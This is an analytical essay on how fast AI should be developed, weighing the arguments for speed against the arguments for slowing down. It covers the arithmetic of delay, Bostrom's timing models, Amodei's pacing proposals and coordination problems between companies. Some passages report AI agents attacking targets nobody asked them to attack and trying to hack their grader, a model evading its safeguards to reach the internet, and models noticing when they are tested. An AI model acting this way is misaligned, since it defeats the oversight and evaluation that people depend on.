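In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2023) wrote, "We believe any deceleration of AI will cost lives," and called deaths that AI would have prevented "a form of murder". He also cites an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that creators of a technology capture only about 2% of its economic value, which leaves the rest for everyone else.

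Fortune (2023) replied by asking whether anyone was seriously calling for slower AI in science and medicine, and about the lives AI could end. The second question is a good one, but the first is weaker because people can slow medicine without calling for it. If medical researchers rely on the same general-purpose models as everyone else, a limit on training stronger models slows them down too.

The US government has adopted much of this position. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance criticised "hand-wringing about safety". *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) quotes him as saying that restrictions would mean "paralyzing one of the most promising technologies we have seen in generations". Later that year, the White House wrote in its AI Action Plan that AI is "far too important to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage".

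On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei published an essay asking AI companies to slow down, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI agreed with him. The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* reports that President Trump responded the next day by saying that "very negative forces" were "bringing up things that won't happen". He said he wanted to stay ahead of China because "whoever wins AI wins". He also said "we could put guardrails", but did not specify any.

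These statements combine three claims that need separate evidence: that people can fix harms after they appear, that the risks are exaggerated, and that a rival will build the technology anyway. The claims can conflict, because if AI is so powerful that whoever wins the race to build it wins everything, it is harder to believe that it couldn't do enormous damage.

### Can people fix harms after they appear?

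Regulators are bad at predicting what a new technology will do, and people learn a lot by using it. Fixing problems as they arise works well if the harm starts small, people notice it, they can trace it to its cause, and they can repair it. Wrong tax advice from a chatbot meets all four conditions. A customer complains, the developer corrects the model, and someone pays the penalty.

The break-in at Hugging Face was probably repairable too. But The Times of Israel reports that Amodei worries a swarm of AI agents could take over the entire internet within 6–12 months and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. People might eventually recover from that, but they could not bring back those killed in a pandemic that someone had engineered with a model's help, and extinction would leave nobody to recover.

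More's principle doesn't clearly settle such cases. He gives irreversible harms priority over temporary ones, certain threats priority over uncertain ones, and immediate threats priority over distant ones. An AI catastrophe would be irreversible, but it is also uncertain.

A defender of innovation can reply that death is just as irreversible for a patient who dies waiting for a cure. That is true, but a society that adopts a cure late still has the cure and can decide to move faster next time, while an extinct society can't correct its mistake.

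People who favor fixing harms as they arise also have a reason to want shared incident reporting, because it helps developers fix those harms without requiring anyone to get permission first.

### Are the risks exaggerated?

Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, considers fears of extinction overblown. He worries more that some people will use AI to oppress, hurt and kill others. This is a reasonable position, but it only changes which safeguards matter most. Someone who holds it should still want developers to test whether their models can help a criminal make a weapon.

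Others suspect that AI companies talk up the danger to advertise their products or to get rules that shut out competitors. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) responds by citing a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences. Most were academics with no company affiliation. More than half thought there was at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power for humanity, and 72% wanted safety research to have higher priority. Alexander adds that the heads of AI companies gave the same warnings before they had companies.

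The survey answers are good evidence that the fear is sincere and extends beyond the companies, but much weaker evidence that the true figure is 10%. Nobody has a track record of forecasting extinctions, and people who are good at building AI may be bad at predicting its effects. The survey question also covered outcomes in which most people survive. Still, the answers make it hard to be confident that the risk is practically zero.

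### Will a rival build it anyway?

Even Amodei, while asking for a slowdown, said that not building AI might put it "in the hands of authoritarian powers". Andreessen thinks liberal democracies with weak technology lose to autocratic rivals. Bostrom says a pause could backfire by driving work underground or towards less scrupulous developers, or, if it exempted national security, by shifting AI from civilian into military hands.

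These are good reasons to doubt that a country would gain much safety by stopping alone, but they don't excuse carelessness. A chemist who sells poison to a murderer can't defend himself by saying that the shop next door would have sold it.

The claim that a rival will build the technology anyway also weakens the argument that delay leads to deaths. Suppose American developers pause for six months while a Chinese company three months behind them carries on. The AI that finds the cures then arrives about three months late instead of six, and patients everywhere benefit unless China keeps the cures to itself. So someone who is sure that a rival will build the technology can't also blame the pause for every death that six months of AI would have prevented. Both arguments keep their full force only if the rival would be slow, would build something much less useful, or would hoard the benefits.

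Someone who uses the rivalry as an argument against any agreement is also assuming that the other side would refuse one. Felix Choussat argues in *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* that the United States and China could stop each other from cheating by giving auditors comprehensive access to the major AI companies, without the futuristic technology that sceptics say they would need. Bostrom is wary of pauses, but he thinks that two closely matched countries might suspend large training runs for a fixed period, with inspectors checking that their biggest AI centres are idle.

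Many safeguards don't raise the problem at all. A company that reports an incident to its competitors loses an afternoon or so.

### The arithmetic of delay

If earlier AI would save a million lives a year, a six-month delay would lead to 500,000 deaths. Since 8 billion people are alive, the delay would prevent as many expected deaths as it caused if it lowered the chance of everyone dying by 500,000 in 8 billion, or 1 in 16,000.

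The more lives AI would save, the more risk a delay has to remove:

| Lives AI would save each year | Cost of a six-month delay | Break-even cut in the chance of everyone's death |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 50,000 | 1 in 160,000 |
| 1 million | 500,000 | 1 in 16,000 |
| 10 million | 5 million | 1 in 1,600 |
| 62 million (every death at today's rate) | 31 million | about 1 in 260 |

Counting years of life instead of lives somewhat favours caution. A cancer patient whom AI saves at 70 might gain 15 years, while the average person would lose about 40 in an extinction. This difference lowers the break-even point for a million lives saved a year to about 1 in 43,000.

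The amount of risk a delay removes is much harder to estimate. If the chance of extinction is 10% and six months of safety work removes a hundredth of it, the chance falls by 0.1 percentage points. That saves an expected 8 million lives, sixteen times the 500,000 lost to the delay in the second row. If the chance is only 1 in 10,000 and the work removes the same fraction, the delay saves an expected 8,000 lives but still leads to 500,000 deaths.

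If the risk is below 1 in 16,000, even a delay that eliminated it would do more harm than good. The claim that the risks are exaggerated is therefore enough to rule out a delay only if the 10% figure is about 1,600 times too high. People who think it is ten times too high still have to ask how much the delay would reduce the risk.

A delay could achieve nothing. If a developer waits six months for a permit while nobody tests its model, the wait removes no risk. A pause could even increase the risk. Bostrom points out that hardware and algorithms might keep improving during a pause, so that AI advances in a dangerous burst once the pause ends. And if people decide that an early pause was pointless, they may refuse a later one that would have been useful.

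Short delays with a definite purpose are therefore much easier to justify than long, vague ones. At a million deaths a year, a two-week delay would lead to about 38,000 deaths. If developers used that time for a test that lowered the chance of extinction by just 1 in 100,000, they would save 80,000 lives in expectation.

The argument for speed is strongest against long delays that could prevent only smaller disasters. To be justified by the risk of a pandemic that kills 10 million people, a six-month delay would have to lower the chance of that pandemic by five percentage points. Very few safeguards could do that, so people who worry mainly about disasters of this size should look for safeguards that take weeks.

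All of this counts only people alive now. If at least 100 trillion people are still to come, as Greaves and MacAskill estimate, the million-lives delay breaks even at 1 in 200 million. Giving each future person a thousandth of the weight of a living one would put the figure at roughly 1 in 216,000, still much lower than if future people were left out.

### Bostrom's two papers on timing

Nick Bostrom has reached nearly opposite conclusions about speed, depending on whom he counts.

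In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) takes the point of view of a utilitarian who wants as many worthwhile lives as possible and values future lives as much as present ones. He assumes that future lives would be worth living and that advanced technology would let people settle other stars. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies around ours, has about 10 trillion stars. If each could support 10 billion people, every second of delay loses the potential for more than 10 trillion lives.

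Bostrom concludes that safety matters far more than speed, even though the argument so far seems to favour speed overwhelmingly. Galaxies last for billions of years, and one per cent of a billion years is 10 million years. So lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years. No realistic policy would delay technology by more than a few decades.

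In his 2026 paper, Bostrom takes a *person-affecting* view, considering only the interests of people who exist now. He compares superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would keep everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years.

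If the launch kills everyone with probability *x*, life expectancy after launching is (1 − *x*) × 1,400 years. This is more than 40 years as long as *x* is below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, *x* would have to be below about 33%.

The 97% figure is easy to misread. It compares launching immediately with *never* launching, and nobody has to choose between those two. So Bostrom also asks how long to wait if safety work keeps reducing the risk. The best wait in years is

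*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)],

where *p* is the risk today, *r* is the rate at which safety work reduces it, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best choice is to launch at once. The forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* includes these results:

| Share of the risk that safety work removes each year | 5% risk today | 20% risk today | 50% risk today | 80% risk today |
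|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | launch at once | launch at once | launch at once | 14.3 years |
| 10% | launch at once | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Waiting often achieves too little to be worth the deaths when safety work is slow, and a short wait is enough when it is very fast. The longest waits are justified when the risk is high and falls slowly but steadily.

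Bostrom's numbers depend heavily on his assumptions. If people value each later year 3% less than the one before, the 8-month wait lengthens to 2.6 years. If life after superintelligence is also twice as good, launching immediately is best again. Cures for ageing that didn't depend on superintelligence could justify waiting for decades, because most people now alive would survive the wait.

One assumption greatly overstates the harm of waiting. To get 40 years of remaining life, Bostrom gives everyone a constant 2.5% chance of dying each year. For 8 billion people that means 200 million deaths a year, but his figure of 170,000 a day comes to only 62 million. Most people are unlikely to die soon and much more likely to die decades from now. Using the actual rate of about 0.8% in the same formula lengthens the 8-month wait to roughly a decade. This correction is rough, since today's population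 will die at a higher rate as it ages, but it suggests that the interests of living people support speed much less than the table implies.

In a more detailed model, Bostrom assumes that safety work goes fastest just after developers have built a system capable of superintelligence, when researchers can study the system itself. On that assumption, it is often best to reach that point quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He also finds that safety tests help if decision-makers are willing to act on the results. He denies that any of this implies a particular policy.

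The papers are more consistent than they look. In 2003 Bostrom wrote that a person-affecting utilitarian would have to balance the risk of dying of old age against the risk of extinction. In 2026 he analyzed that tradeoff and left future generations for another paper. A commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* defended the person-affecting view as one part of a more plausible, more complicated morality. That seems right, so nobody should set the pace of AI by the 2026 results alone.

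### Who takes the gamble

A surgical patient chooses the operation and is the one who takes the risk and gets the benefit, whereas a few AI companies would be making that choice for everyone. Bostrom notes that his probability of doom can also stand for the fraction of people who die. His simplest model then implies that it would be better to kill 97% of humanity so that the other 3% can live 1,400 years, because people would live 42 years on average, more than the 40 they could otherwise expect. Hardly anyone would accept that, but if a lottery chose the victims, an ex ante contractualist would have some trouble explaining why it should be rejected, since everyone's life expectancy would go up.

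Defenders of speed can answer that delay also harms people, often those who are already worse off. Bostrom argues that people who are old, sick or poor have the least to lose from an early launch and the most to gain, so a policy that gives priority to the worst-off should favor moving faster. This argument is serious for the old and the sick but less convincing for the poor, who benefit only if the new medicine reaches them, and his model simply assumes that it does.

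Not all older people want to take the bet, either. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, who is 58, worries in *Full speed ahead* that an AI catastrophe will kill him before he is 65. He calls accelerationism "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argues in *Suicidal Compassion* (2026) that utilitarians at AI companies imagine a cosmos filled with blissful AIs and might risk human extinction to create it. *Astronomical Waste* shows how someone could reach that position. Bostrom counts simulated minds as lives, which raises the estimated loss from delaying space colonization from about 10 trillion lives a second to about 10²⁹. He also defines an existential risk as a threat to "Earth-originating intelligent life", not to humans in particular, so it might not be a catastrophe if AIs replaced humanity and flourished. A utilitarian who believed this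 could accept a high chance of human extinction and still think the expected outcome excellent.

A utilitarian could reply that the same reasoning is a reason for great patience, since a delay of a few decades matters very little compared with getting the outcome right. But this only helps if the utilitarian cares whether humans survive. One who thinks happy AIs would do just as well might use the delay to make sure that the AIs are happy. It isn't clear how many people at AI companies hold this view, but if even a few who do are making the decisions, the public has a good reason not to let the companies decide how much risk is acceptable.

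Self-interest can also lead to extreme gambles. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) found that humanity might rationally accept an existential risk of a few per cent, and that selfish people who value their own survival should accept more. He concluded that spreading safety techniques may not always reduce existential risk. Suppose a developer would accept a 10% chance of extinction, and is waiting because the chance is 20%. If other companies share a technique that halves the risk, this developer will launch, even though waiting longer might have brought the risk down to 2%.

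## Whether safety should be built alongside progress or before it

People who accept a duty to make AI safe can still disagree about whether developers should build safeguards alongside stronger models or before them. Amodei has argued for years that developers should build both at once, but in 2026 he came to think that they must also slow down.

### Choosing which technologies come first

In 2002 Bostrom proposed *differential technological development*. He argued that people should try to slow dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against other technologies. The order matters because a vaccine against an engineered virus saves far more people if it exists before the virus escapes.

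Twenty years later the biosecurity researcher Jonas Sandbrink and his colleagues turned the idea into a principle for research funders and regulators, which they called *differential technology development*. They would delay technologies that increase risk and advance those that reduce it, which they sort into three groups:

- *Safety technologies* make a risky technology itself less dangerous. A training method that stops a model from ignoring instructions is one.
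- *Defensive technologies* protect people from it, as software that repairs security holes protects them from AI hackers.
- *Substitute technologies* provide similar benefits with less risk. A model that only predicts the shapes of proteins might give drug researchers much of what they want from a general-purpose agent.

The principle is useful only if people can roughly foresee what a technology will do and can influence when it arrives. Sandbrink and his colleagues think both are sometimes possible, even after a harmful technology has started to spread.

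Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed a similar approach in 2023 called *defensive acceleration*, or d/acc. He shares the accelerationists' enthusiasm for technology, but wants to speed up technologies that make defence easier than attack, such as air filters, vaccines and secure software. He also wants many people to control these defences, in case a single protector abuses its power. In 2025 he added a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two in an emergency.

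Defensive AI is often hard to tell from offensive AI. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, many of them found by its models. An attacker could use the same skill to break in. So it often matters most who gets to use such a model first, and for what.

### Does safety pay for itself?

A common argument for building safeguards alongside progress is that people adopt technology they trust. Airlines would sell far fewer tickets if planes crashed as often as they did in the 1930s, and a hospital will hesitate to buy another AI model after one has recommended a fatal dose.

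Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said in September 2026 that AI safety and development must accelerate together (The Korea Daily, *Jensen Huang — AI Safety and Development Must Accelerate Together*, 2026). CBS News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang calls for AI to be developed* quotes him as wanting development to go "as fast as we can". He still thinks companies that can't control their models shouldn't ship them, and he supports outside auditors (Dina, *'Don't ship the product'*, 2026). But he also said that safety doesn't require new regulation (Park, 2026).

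A rule about releasing models would not have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, which happened during a test. It would also do little about a model that a company uses only internally, for example to build its next one.

Huang's view also runs together two claims, that safety *helps* innovation and that safety is *worth* some innovation. Suppose a developer is considering three safety tests that cost $20 million each:

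| | Extra profit because customers trust the product | Harm to outsiders that the test prevents | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test A | $50 million | none | The developer gains $30 million |
| Test B | $5 million | $100 million | The developer loses $15 million, but society gains $85 million |
| Test C | $5 million | $2 million | Society loses $13 million |

If every safety measure benefited its developer, as test A does, self-interest would be reason enough to adopt them all, without any argument about duties. The moral argument is needed for measures like test B, which is worth running even though it leaves the developer with less money for innovation. Huang might show that many measures resemble test A, but that wouldn't mean a developer should adopt only those.

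Trust is also an imperfect guide to safety. Customers respond to the dangers they notice, and they may not care about dangers to other people. For example, people bought cars for decades before most had seat belts.

By contrast, Amodei's June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* describes a dilemma between innovation and safety, in which regulation prevents harm but can also make products less beneficial and discourage people from inventing new ones.

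Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on 30 November, the day it announced that it was delaying its next model, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). This is only weak evidence that safety pays, because the company had been on the stock market for less than two weeks and investors may have thought the delay too short to matter.

### How Amodei came to favour slowing down

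Amodei calls Anthropic's strategy a "race to the top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he thinks the risk of disaster from AI depends on how people build it and isn't fixed like the odds of a dice roll, so a careful company can make the whole industry safer. It can publish safety techniques for others to copy and use its reputation to attract staff. When recruits tell him they chose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which then tend to become much more interested in the practice.

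He says this does not mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. He admits that a leading company has more influence over its rivals but also speeds up the whole field.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that this is a bad bargain, because Anthropic encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety, and even its own practices are "woefully inadequate". He adds that a company can set a good example from second place, as Amodei concedes. This is a good objection because it means Anthropic needs another reason to stay in front. Amodei's other reason is that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

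Until 2026 the regulation he supported was mostly about transparency. He feared that if lawmakers wrote detailed rules before anyone knew what form the risks would take, companies would do pointless paperwork while the real dangers went unaddressed. By June he thought the dangers were clear enough, largely because Claude Mythos Preview had shown how much damage a model could do to computer security.

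Amodei therefore proposed regulating frontier AI somewhat as the US government regulates aircraft. Outside testers would examine the most powerful models for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could block a model that failed. In its framework, published the same month, Anthropic acknowledged that it was more confident about some parts than others.

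In his June essay, Amodei asks for less caution in some places. He worries that drug regulators, who typically take seven or eight years to deal with a new drug, will be overwhelmed by the drugs that AI helps discover. He wants them to prepare now to accept AI simulations in place of some animal tests and parts of clinical trials, once the simulations work. His approach resembles differential development, since it would slow the riskiest models while removing obstacles to medicines. Faster approval also answers part of the argument about deaths from delay. If it brought a cure forward by two years, patients could still get the cure sooner despite a six-month delay in AI.

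Three months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) said that investing in safety was no longer enough and that capabilities had to grow more slowly. He gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI, which is known as *recursive self-improvement*. The second was that, at Hugging Face, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets nobody asked them to attack and had tried to hack the program grading them. He feared what a more capable swarm with the same faults could do.

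Money alone might not keep safety work from falling behind. Suppose a new model takes 12 months to build and needs six months of safety work, so the safety team finishes with time to spare. If AI cuts the building time to three months, the team falls three months further behind with every model unless it doubles its speed. Hiring may help, but if it doesn't help enough, the developer has to delay its models until the safety work is done.

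Amodei proposed three steps. First, every frontier developer would give embedded outside evaluators nearly the same access as staff. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with government help where competition law hinders this. Third, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. He stressed that pacing doesn't mean halting training.

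His November essay set out five principles for legislation. The first would require risk assessments, which Parekh says would apply whenever a frontier model starts training or internal use. The other four go further than anything Anthropic has done alone:

| Principle | What the law would require | What Anthropic has done so far |
|---|---|---|
| Testing and auditing | Mandatory tests by the government or licensed outsiders, with power to block both release and internal training | Paused general release of new frontier models until its filters for misuse improve |
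| Embedded evaluators | Evaluators at every frontier developer | Started working with them |
| Speed limit | A wait of perhaps 60–90 days before a much stronger model can help improve later ones | Adopted a 14-day wait, as an experiment |
| Pacing | No training or release past certain capability thresholds without matching gains in safety | Delayed training its next model from November until at least January |

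Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that Anthropic is also moving more than 100 employees to safety work. In a very small-scale example of differential development, staff may use the new model during the 14 days for safety and security work, but not for research on making future models more capable.

According to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, Amodei said no security incident had prompted Anthropic's delay. OpenAI, by contrast, had delayed training its most powerful models in September because an internal model got around its safeguards and reached the internet without permission. On the same day as Amodei's essay, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared safety standards and limits, to be revised over time, on how far AI should surpass human intelligence.

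### The case for stopping first

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old Anthropic researcher, resigned publicly on 8 September 2026, four days before Amodei first called for pacing. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote in a post that more than 100 million people saw.

*An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises Coxon's argument that AI companies' safety work is real but inadequate for the pressure they are under. In his view, researchers see the dangers but carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop. He also thinks private companies shouldn't be making this decision alone.

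Coxon left Anthropic two months before any of his shares would have vested, so he had little financial reason to exaggerate the power of its models. But he had worked there for only four months, and he told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had not seen the company compromise safety to keep up with competitors. His claim that companies under pressure to race "have to cut corners" was a prediction.

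Team Human, a campaign led by online video creators who say they have more than 300 million subscribers between them, wants governments to slow AI development by treaty. Its *Keep Humans in Control of AI* proposes tracking the specialised chips that AI developers need, much as governments track nuclear material, and creating a watchdog like the International Atomic Energy Agency. It also supports the stricter demand that nobody build smarter-than-human AI without both public consent and a scientific consensus that it would be safe.

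That would be a moratorium on one kind of AI. Clinics and schools could keep finding new uses for existing models, so it would stop much less innovation than the word suggests. Team Human cites a September 2026 poll in which 68% of voters backed a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence, though people might answer differently if reminded that a pause could also delay cures.

Amodei says that Anthropic would stop building AI if it came to believe that doing so safely was impossible. Supporters of a moratorium would allow development only once someone had shown that it could be done safely. If the evidence stays unclear for years, development would continue under Amodei's rule but not under a moratorium.

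The main argument for building safety first is that safeguards built during a race arrive late or get traded away. There is good evidence that they arrive late. In June Amodei proposed testing models before release, but by November he also wanted regulators to be able to block training. Anthropic is now holding back new models because its filters for misuse aren't good enough, which means its models' capabilities got ahead of its safeguards. But it did hold them back, so supporters of building both together could say that the system worked.

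The best evidence that competition weakens safeguards is that Amodei's company has adopted only a 14-day wait, although he thinks the law should require 60–90 days.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, is nearly speechless at how inadequate he finds the shorter wait. He compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and he thinks the driver should stop the car. In September he thought Amodei was offering to slow to 50 km/h, but he now thinks the offer is closer to 85.

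He supposes that Anthropic will lose control of its AI after six more generations of models. Anthropic's voluntary wait of 14 days per generation would add 84 days, while the 60–90 day waits in Amodei's legal proposal would add 12 to 18 months. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, so his legal proposal might provide roughly the time he says is useful, while the voluntary wait provides less than a quarter of it. Both estimates of the added time are probably too high, since researchers can keep improving capabilities with older models during each wait.

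The harm from a moratorium depends on how long it lasts. If earlier AI would save a million lives a year, a ten-year moratorium would lead to 10 million deaths. To save as many lives in expectation, it would have to lower the chance of everyone dying by 0.125 percentage points. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. If he is right, the moratorium only has to remove about an eightieth of that risk. If AI would prevent every death in the world, the moratorium has to remove more than three-quarters of the risk. So for someone who shares Hubinger's estimate and has modest hopes for medicine, the main objection to a moratorium is that it wouldn't hold, rather than the deaths from delay.

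### Would a halt hold?

Amodei considers stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable. The basic method for training a powerful model is widely known, and governments have strong economic and military reasons to use it. If democracies stopped and authoritarian states continued, the authoritarian states would eventually have the most powerful AI.

Supporters of a moratorium agree that this is a danger, which is why most of them want an international agreement. Frontier models need large numbers of specialised chips, which inspectors can count more easily than they can monitor research. But as algorithms improve, developers may need fewer chips for the same result, so inspectors would have to watch smaller and smaller data centres. This might make a twenty-year halt very hard to enforce, even if a two-year halt could be enforced.

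Some people think the careful companies should stop even without an agreement, which they call SURA ("stop unilaterally, raise awareness"). Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, argues that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason not to stop. Häggström thinks a company on track to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that, whatever its competitors do.

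Amodei admits that a leading AI company speeds up the whole field, so the field would probably slow somewhat if one stopped on its own. However, that company's customers and researchers might move to a less careful rival, and nobody knows how the two effects would balance.

The size of the American lead also limits how long the United States can wait by itself. ABC News reports Amodei's estimate that US companies are rarely more than 6–12 months ahead of Chinese models. If waiting periods delayed only American developers, and by their full length, a 90-day wait for each generation of models would use up a six-month lead in two generations, and a 60-day wait would use up a 12-month lead in six. This supports Amodei's view that long waits eventually require an agreement with China, but it also suggests that the United States could manage a first wait of two or three months without one.

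The blogger Scott Alexander supports a global pause but opposes SURA. He wants to keep open a fallback called Plan C, in which the more careful companies get as far ahead as they can. As AI becomes really dangerous, they would pause together and use their lead to work on safety, then release a safe system just before the others catch up.

Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, objects that anyone who thinks they are the good guys can justify the same plan. If several companies or countries follow it, they all speed up, and each has less time left for safety. He compares the plan to violence, which works as well for bad people as for good ones. Alexander could answer that some companies are more careful than others. But outsiders would have to trust a company to stop at the critical moment, when its lead would be most valuable and its rivals closest to taking it.

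According to EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company*, Buterin wants safety to depend less on any one company and favours open access to models, defences spread among many people, cryptographic checks and international oversight. Open access would reduce the concentration of power, but it would make a later halt harder to enforce, since nobody can withdraw a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

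### Can safety research keep up?

Much of the disagreement about timing comes from the factual questions of whether safety research can keep pace with capabilities and whether it needs more capable models to study.

The evidence from 2026 on the first question is mostly discouraging. After reviewing Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff, METR estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's researchers believed much of the acceleration came from AI itself. Safety research would have had to speed up by about as much to keep pace.

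Hubinger doesn't think it is on track. In his reply to Coxon, which Stanciuc quotes, he praised Anthropic's efforts but admitted that the company had no plan yet for the alignment of superintelligence. *Alignment* means getting an AI system to act in line with human values and intentions. Hubinger runs this research and had no obvious reason to make his employer look unprepared, so his assessment deserves a lot of weight. But his figure of more than 10% is a personal estimate, and he was describing superintelligence, which is harder to make safe than next year's model.

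AI also speeds up some safety work, as the 18,000 security issues show. It is well suited to finding such flaws because a program can often check whether a suspected flaw is real. Checking whether a model is honest or only appears to be is much harder. So AI may help computer security keep up while alignment falls behind. Developers could then protect a model well against theft without understanding its behaviour.

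Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models of that time couldn't deceive people or carry out cyberattacks to any significant degree, so studying them would have taught researchers little about alignment. Bostrom's "swift to harbor, slow to berth" rests on a similar assumption, that safety researchers learn fastest once they can study the dangerous system itself. The Hugging Face incident supports this view, since nobody could have studied how a swarm of agents goes wrong before agents could work in swarms.

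But Amodei also calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". If that is true, researchers already have plenty to study, and his argument against a pause in 2023 now supports one. Anthropic's own delay also supports a pause, because it is based on the assumption that staff can make useful progress on alignment before the next model exists.

The best argument for building safety alongside progress is that some problems may appear only in stronger models, so researchers who stopped at today's models would solve the wrong problems. But stronger models may be harder to study. Coxon said it was "just a daily fact" of his work that models know when they are being tested and think about it. If a model behaves well because it has noticed the test, researchers learn little about how it will behave elsewhere.

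Amodei's waiting periods make the most sense if safety researchers know what to do and mainly need more time. If Hubinger is right that there is no plan yet for superintelligence, nobody can say whether 90 days is enough, and it would be better to set a condition than a date. Amodei's fifth principle does this by blocking models whose safety hasn't kept up with their capabilities. If regulators set a standard that no developer could meet, his law would become a moratorium.

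## Why one company's care may not be enough

A developer could accept a duty to make its own models safe but see no reason to fund shared safety infrastructure, arguing that a joint body would have nothing left to do if every company looked after its own models. Whether this is right depends partly on who benefits from a company's safety spending and how its rivals respond.

### Why each company holds back

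Suppose five companies can each put $10 million into shared safety tests, and each contribution prevents accidents that would cost every company $6 million. A company that contributes alone saves $6 million, so it loses $4 million, although the five companies together gain a net $20 million.

| Other companies that contribute | Result for a company that contributes | Result for a company that doesn't |
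|---|---|---|
| 0 | −$4 million | $0 |
| 1 | $2 million | $6 million |
| 2 | $8 million | $12 million |
| 3 | $14 million | $18 million |
| 4 | $20 million | $24 million |

A company is $4 million better off not contributing, whatever the others do. If all five reason this way, each ends up with nothing instead of $20 million. Someone who benefits from a common effort without paying for it is a *free rider*. Game theorists call the two-player version of this problem the prisoner's dilemma. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* applies the term to AI companies' reluctance to slow down alone.

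An agreement can be worthwhile even if not every company joins. Two companies that bound themselves to contribute would gain $2 million each even if the other three paid nothing. But the three free riders would gain $12 million each, and a company that cares mainly about staying ahead may care more about falling $10 million behind than about gaining $2 million. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) count an unwarranted focus on relative gains among the misconceptions that hinder cooperation. That focus is more warranted if the companies really are in a race.

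The problem gets harder if most of the benefit goes to the public. Suppose a $10 million contribution is worth only $1 million to each of the five companies but $25 million to the public. Each contribution still produces $30 million in total benefit, but if all five companies contribute, each spends $10 million and gets back only $5 million. They have no financial reason to sign an agreement to contribute, even one that binds them all.

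| What each of the five companies gets back from one $10 million contribution | What a company that cares only about money will do |
|---|---|
| More than $10 million | Contribute without any agreement |
| $2–10 million | Hold back unless an agreement binds the others too |
| Less than $2 million | Refuse even a binding agreement |

Tests for hacking ability mainly protect strangers, so they may belong in the bottom row. They also benefit the companies, since a disaster at one would probably bring lawsuits and stricter rules for all. But an industry body funded voluntarily by its members will tend to pay for the safeguards that help those members. Somebody else has to pay for the rest or require the companies to do so.

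### Which parts of safety are public goods

In 2024, Chinese and Western scientists, including the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, met in Venice and called on states to recognise AI safety as a global public good. According to Gardels, in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, they wanted independent funds for safety and verification research, eventually equal to a third of AI research and development spending.

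The label doesn't fit everything that "AI safety" covers. Blomquist and colleagues think it fits testing protocols, procedures for responding to incidents, and the knowledge that safety research produces. Computing power, research funding and specialists don't qualify, because if one laboratory is using them, another can't. So publishing a test for free doesn't give every company the means to run it.

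Some safety work is also hard to separate from work on capabilities. A better understanding of what happens inside a model may help people oversee it, but may also help them build a more capable one. Blomquist and colleagues think shutdown mechanisms, tools for detecting harmful content and incident procedures are easier to separate. A developer therefore has a fairly good excuse for keeping some alignment techniques private, but not for withholding information about an accident.

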